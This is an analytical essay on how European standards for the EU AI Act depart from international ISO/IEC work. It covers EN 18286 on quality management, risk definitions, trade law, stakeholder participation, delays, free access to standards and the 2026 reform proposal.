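The road map's warning about products also applies to EN 18286. Naderi and colleagues point out that the standard is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing a product's conformity. Separate European standards, most of them unfinished, are to specify the requirements for risk, data, logging, accuracy and security. The road map did not anticipate a law that would require a management system and tie it to individual products. The clauses of EN 18286 on design, testing and monitoring are therefore closer to the medical device standard ISO 13485 than to ISO/IEC 42001.

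### A hiring company that already has a certificate

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could reuse most of its general management: the responsibilities of senior staff, training, document control, planning and regular reviews. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high in all these areas. The company would have to redefine the scope, though, because its certificate covers the organisation, while EN 18286 covers named AI systems.

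The first additions apply before the product goes on sale. The company has to write a strategy showing how it will meet each legal requirement that applies to the ranking software, turn those requirements into a specification for the product, and test the software against it. Its data procedures have to cover the applicants' records used in training, from collection and labelling to storage and deletion. It also needs technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for the employers who will use the product.

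Once employers are using the software, the company has to monitor how it performs and report serious incidents. Under the enquiry draft, a serious incident can be a death, an injury or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If the software starts ranking women below equally qualified men, the company may have a reportable incident even if no employer has complained. The company also needs a procedure for communicating with the authorities, a requirement that Naderi and colleagues find missing from ISO/IEC 42001.

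Here the Act protects the applicants, who are not the company's customers. An annex to the draft describes how to consult people whose rights a system might affect. When judging the severity of a possible harm, a provider has to consider how many people it would affect, whether those people include minors or others at disproportionate risk, and whether the harm could be undone. An employer buying the software would have little reason to insist on any of this.

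Naderi and colleagues say the additions are "not additional bureaucracy", but a small company may find the documentation burdensome. Smith explains that most providers of high-risk systems can check their own quality management system, while certain biometric systems need an independent assessor. The slides by Naderi and colleagues are therefore too broad in suggesting that every such provider needs an outside assessment. The hiring company could follow EN 18286 without buying a second certificate. It also has until 2 December 2027, when the obligations for hiring systems now begin under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

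A company whose AI isn't high-risk would get much less from EN 18286. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could assess such a company against about 47% of the clauses as written and another 37% with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16%, including the compliance strategy and the monitoring of products after sale, would have almost no content. The percentages are rough, but they suggest that SC 42 would have struggled to write this standard for the whole world because its central clauses depend on the Act.

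### Two meanings of risk

The disagreement over risk management starts with the definition of risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. These definitions can lead a company to do different things.

Suppose the hiring company's software might unfairly reject disabled applicants. Under the ISO definition, the risk is the effect on the company's objectives, through lost contracts, lawsuits or a damaged reputation. The company could reduce that risk by buying insurance or by writing a contract that makes employers liable, but neither would help the applicants. Under the Act's definition, the risk falls only if the software unfairly rejects fewer people or the consequences for them become less serious. An organisation can make protecting applicants one of its objectives,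 which brings the two definitions close together, but the ISO definition doesn't require it to.

ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's standard on AI risk management, fell short for this reason and because it contains only guidance. Europe adopted it anyway in February 2024. The JRC wanted a standard closer to those that support EU product safety laws, but which also covered fundamental rights. Providers would have to document that they had identified and dealt with all relevant foreseeable risks, and show by testing that their measures worked. The JRC wanted clear criteria for choosing and testing remedies, though it did not expect the standard to prescribe one for every system, which would hardly be possible.

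By September 2024 JTC 21 had declined to develop two central standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC. ETUC's newsletter gives the reason as "the specificities of the European context". That is vague, but the newsletter's dashboard also lists a standard on AI-enhanced nudging that JTC 21 had agreed to develop internationally, and that project needed a new proposal "to remove European references". A nudging standard can probably do without those references, but a risk management standard for the Act would lose its legal purpose.

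JTC 21 decided subject by subject. It kept working with SC 42 on logging and on evaluating language systems, and ISO was to lead both projects. The refusal was therefore an exception to "international first", although it covered the risk standard and the framework meant to address most of the Act's other technical requirements.

Work on the European risk standard, prEN 18228, has been slow. In 2024 one working group set up three teams for it, covering terminology, how much risk is acceptable, and how to fit the standard into companies' existing risk management. It was still a working draft in October 2025, and Naderi and colleagues listed it as a draft in July 2026. The delay also affects EN 18286, whose enquiry draft took seven definitions from prEN 18228, including those of risk, harm and severity. If JTC 21 changes any of them before it finishes prEN 18228, the two standards, which companies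 are meant to use together, could define basic terms differently.

### Data quality and robustness

The road map had recommended following SC 42 on data quality and robustness too. JTC 21 largely did so on data. By September 2024 it had voted to adopt the ISO/IEC 5259 series directly, soon after SC 42 published three of the four main parts. But it was also drafting its own standard on the quality and governance of datasets. The JRC had argued that the Act needed more than the ISO/IEC work offered: measures chosen for the risks of a particular system, evidence that they work, and attention to whether the data represent the people the system will affect. For example, a hiring company can use a general data quality series to measure errors and gaps in its records, but this doesn't establish that the records are suitable for ranking applicants.

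On robustness, SC 42 had little to offer beyond the overview that Europe adopted. According to the dashboard reprinted by ETUC, not much more content was available, "since this is the frontier of research at the moment". JTC 21 was considering further parts of the series, on formal and statistical methods. The JRC thought harmonised standards could build on the techniques that ISO/IEC had begun to cover, with a European standard setting general rules for choosing and testing them. The difficulty here came mostly from immature science and partly from the law's need for firm requirements, and had little to do with European values.

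| Subject | Road map's forecast | What happened to SC 42's work | Main European standard for the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | Follow SC 42 | Adopted unchanged in March 2026, without legal effect | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 |
| Data quality | Follow SC 42 | JTC 21 voted in 2024 to adopt the ISO/IEC 5259 series | prEN 18284, still a draft in July 2026 |
| Robustness | Follow SC 42 | Overview adopted as a technical report; further parts under consideration in 2024 | prEN 18229-2, still a draft in July 2026 |

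## The dispute over how far Europe should diverge

JTC 21's choice to write its own standards on quality management and risk is open to two criticisms. Companies and trade officials have reason to worry about the cost of separate European rules and the EU's duties under world trade law. Public-interest campaigners ask whether a European committee with many industry experts protects the public any better than an international one.

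### Cost, influence and trade law

A company that sells hiring software in Germany, Japan and Canada would rather prepare one set of procedures and have one auditor check them. Each European requirement that goes beyond the international standard adds work, and a small company has fewer sales to spread the cost over. *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), applies a similar argument to the technical rules that the Commission can write itself when harmonised standards are missing. The agency wants careful coordination to keep those rules consistent with international standards, so that they don't undermine Europe's competitiveness over time.

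A shared standard saves companies less than it seems to, though. The European Commission pointed out in February 2026, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that companies use harmonised standards mainly for legal certainty, which an international standard alone doesn't give them. Much of the extra work also comes from the Act itself, which would require a compliance strategy and incident reporting even without JTC 21's EN 18286.

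A second argument is that divergence could weaken Europe's influence in SC 42. Experts who spend their time in JTC 21 have less for SC 42, and other countries may be less willing to accept European wording if Europe will write its own standard anyway. The Commission now stresses the opposite effect. Its executive vice-president Stéphane Séjourné, quoted in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), said Europe must set rules rather than "simply follow standards designed elsewhere". The Commission reasons that jurisdictions which invest in standards are more likely to see others adopt them. That may prove true of EN 18286, but the standard has only had legal effect since October, so there is no evidence yet.

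World trade law gives the case for international standards some legal force. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their product regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or safety. A parallel code for voluntary standards also allows a departure when the international text gives too little protection.

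The EU has lost a case under this rule. It had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, although an international food standard let sellers of similar fish use the name with a qualifier, such as the country of origin. Peru complained and won in 2002. But the WTO's Appellate Body also ruled that the complaining country must prove that the international standard would have been effective and appropriate.

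A country that objected to EN 18286 would therefore have to show that ISO/IEC 42001 could fulfil the purpose of Article 17 of the AI Act. That would be difficult because the European Commission has already ruled the international standard unsuitable for that purpose, for much the same reasons as the JRC. The WTO agreement doesn't name fundamental rights among its legitimate aims, but its list is open-ended. A complaint about a subject like data quality might have had a better chance if Europe had ignored SC 42's measures, but it didn't. The agreement covers trade in goods, so it may not apply to AI that a company sells purely as an online service.

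Trade law therefore allows Europe to depart from international standards, provided it has a reason each time. JTC 21's reasons for its quality management standard seem good enough.

### Who gets to take part

The case for European requirements rests partly on the EU fundamental rights that a global text need not reflect, and partly on who helps write the standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) requires the European standards organisations to encourage small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups to take part. The rules also cover national standards bodies in the EU, but they do not bind ISO or IEC.

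The EU pays four organisations to represent these groups: Small Business Standards, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and ETUC for workers. Their average annual grants range from €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, and cover all their standardisation work, of which AI is a small part. According to the European Commission, all four follow JTC 21, though ECOS seems mostly to monitor it. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, so an organisation with a public mandate ran the group that produced EN 18286. The Commission acknowledges that the four organisations still find it hard to contribute to international standards, mainly because the work is long and expensive.

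Europe has an advantage here, but critics say it is far too small. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, drew on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. It accused Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google, among others, of pushing for "permissive, light-weight standards", and said independent experts and civil society were outnumbered and underfunded. By its count, 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

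The European Commission has a figure that seems to contradict this. A questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both could be roughly right. An independent consultant who advises technology companies might count as corporate in one survey and independent in the other, and a questionnaire covers only the people who answer it. Nobody outside the committee can check, because its online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. The Commission says it has no official statistics of its own.

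Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. A company that pays three engineers to draft text full time will probably shape a standard more than ten volunteers who read it in the evening. The Commission defends industry's central role by saying that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes technical expertise. That is a good reason to include companies, but it doesn't address how much influence they have. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* argues that the consultation bodies the Act created won't correct the imbalance, because their advice is not binding. It adds that most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, which makes the wording of the standards matter more.

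### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which would mean publishing experts' affiliations, making consultants name their clients, and releasing minutes and working documents.

Moving the drafting from SC 42 to JTC 21 had done little to reduce secrecy. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the bodies that cooperate in their work. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting must not reveal who else attended or whom those people represent. CEN and ISO jointly own the platform that holds the documents. When the campaigners asked for the minutes of one working group, the Commission answered that the department responsible did not receive minutes directly and held no list of affiliations. However, several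 Commission officials can log in to the platform, and seven are registered as observers in JTC 21.

The Commission objected to the expert-group rules mainly because they require members to have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs the experts, since a committee can admit a Google engineer and still name the employer. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. They sell standards, so free drafts might reduce their sales, but it is hard to see how a list of participants would.

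The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviewed the substance of a standard before approving it. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced the decision under a headline about this request, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

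A European committee is therefore open to public oversight in ways that SC 42 isn't. Commission officials attend its meetings, it reports to the Commission every six months, and a complaint about the process can reach an EU watchdog. Governments and the European Parliament can also formally object to a cited standard, but they could do the same for an international text that Europe had adopted and cited.

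### How much of the delay came from writing new standards

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline set in the European Commission's request of May 2023. The first standard supporting the AI Act to have legal effect was EN 18286, about 18 months after that deadline. In February 2026 the Commission wrote that it was "aware and concerned" and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. It had no plans at that stage to write common specifications, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

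Because of the delay, an amendment adopted in 2026 moved the start of high-risk duties for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Companies have 16 more months to prepare, but job applicants have to wait that much longer for rules that are supposed to protect them.

Europe's decision to write its own texts is partly to blame for the delay. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Such problems are likely when a committee designs a whole set of connected standards at once. The European risk management standard is still unfinished.

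But the deadline was unrealistic on any route. It allowed less than two years, while the Commission estimates, according to EUbusiness, that a standard takes six years on average. The law was also still changing during the experts' first year of work.

Adopting international standards has not been quick either. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 in less time than CEN took to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. Writing new standards probably explains a good part of the delay on risk management, but much less of the delay in other areas. Faster adoption would have given companies more standards in 2025, but by the Commission's assessment the most important of them would have had no legal effect.

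The attempts to catch up also had drawbacks. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) covers two decisions by the CEN-CENELEC Technical Board, which oversees the whole standards programme. On 30 September 2025 the board prioritised the harmonised AI standards over proposals for new projects, while acknowledging that some of those proposals met a market need. In October it added the option to skip the final vote and assigned a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish the most delayed drafts.

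Both October measures save time by giving people fewer chances to object. A consumer group that can't send someone to every drafting meeting depends on the later stages, and a comment held over for the next edition may not be addressed for years. If a few well-funded participants already have too much influence in JTC 21, as critics complain, a smaller drafting group makes that problem worse. Still, the working groups had already had years to reach agreement, and a standard can't protect anyone until it is finished. EN 18286 still went through a final vote.

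### Free access and the copyright conflict

Standards bodies fund much of their work by selling standards, which is awkward when those standards have legal effect. In 2016, in a dispute over crushed stone used in an Irish building, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, later asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. In March 2024 the court ruled in their favour, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure.

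The European Commission accepts that it must now disclose such standards, but only once the Official Journal has cited them. It reads the ruling as excluding drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) reproduces a letter in which Anjinho took a more open view, writing that the court had ruled on finished standards and taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Official Journal cited EN 18286 in October 2026, so on the Commission's reading the public is entitled to see it.

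The ruling threatens ISO and IEC commercially. If the Official Journal cited a European standard identical to an international one, and the Commission had to provide it for free, buyers outside Europe could read the European copy instead of paying for the original. ISO and IEC have sued the Commission over access to standards.

The conflict could push Europe away from international texts even where their content fits. ISO and IEC might refuse to let Europe use a standard for legal purposes, or JTC 21 might write its own version to avoid the argument. Citing an ISO text as a normative reference may not solve the problem, because companies would need that text to comply, and someone could argue that it must be free too. EN 18286 avoids this difficulty if the published version, like the enquiry draft, has no normative references. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026),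 an article for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, lists access to harmonised standards and its effect on the use of international standards in EU rules among the problems that led to reform.

Common specifications would be EU legislation, so the public could read them for free, but the Commission would still need permission to copy an ISO text into them. Kommerskollegium describes the copyright issue as unresolved and wants a solution that keeps the specifications accessible and compatible with international standards.

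### What the October 2026 proposal would change

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012. It had political reasons to hurry. The Commission counts slow standard-setting among the ten worst barriers in the single market, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, an article from KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety in standardisation. The Commission expects the reform to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

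The most important change for international standards is that the Commission could make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under conditions and safeguards. It could also send requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), from a Greek organisation for open technologies, calls this perhaps the most significant part of the proposal, because many important software standards come from bodies with no official status in the EU. The proposal might allow an SC 42 text to gain legal effect without going through CEN or CENELEC, but the text would still have to meet the law's requirements, which ISO/IEC 42001 would fail to do for the same reasons as before.

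Interim documents could also support a claim of conformity before the full standard is finished. For AI, this might have helped in 2025, when most of the European texts were still drafts. Common specifications would remain a fallback. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ wants the Commission to keep them as a last resort, and objects that a separate legislative package sets out a different procedure for them.

The proposal partly meets Corporate Europe Observatory's requests on participation, since it would require standards bodies to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard. It would also strengthen their duties towards small businesses and civil society. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December with two other business associations, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation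 of small firms.

The proposal would also write into law free access to standards developed under EU law, through public repositories. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of using more outside specifications, because ISO and IEC would lose sales if the EU adopted their standards, whereas an open-source group that already publishes its work for free would lose nothing. Parliament and the Council must now examine the proposal. Unless they find a way to compensate ISO and IEC, the reform could make international standards commercially harder to obtain, even while making it legally easier to use them.
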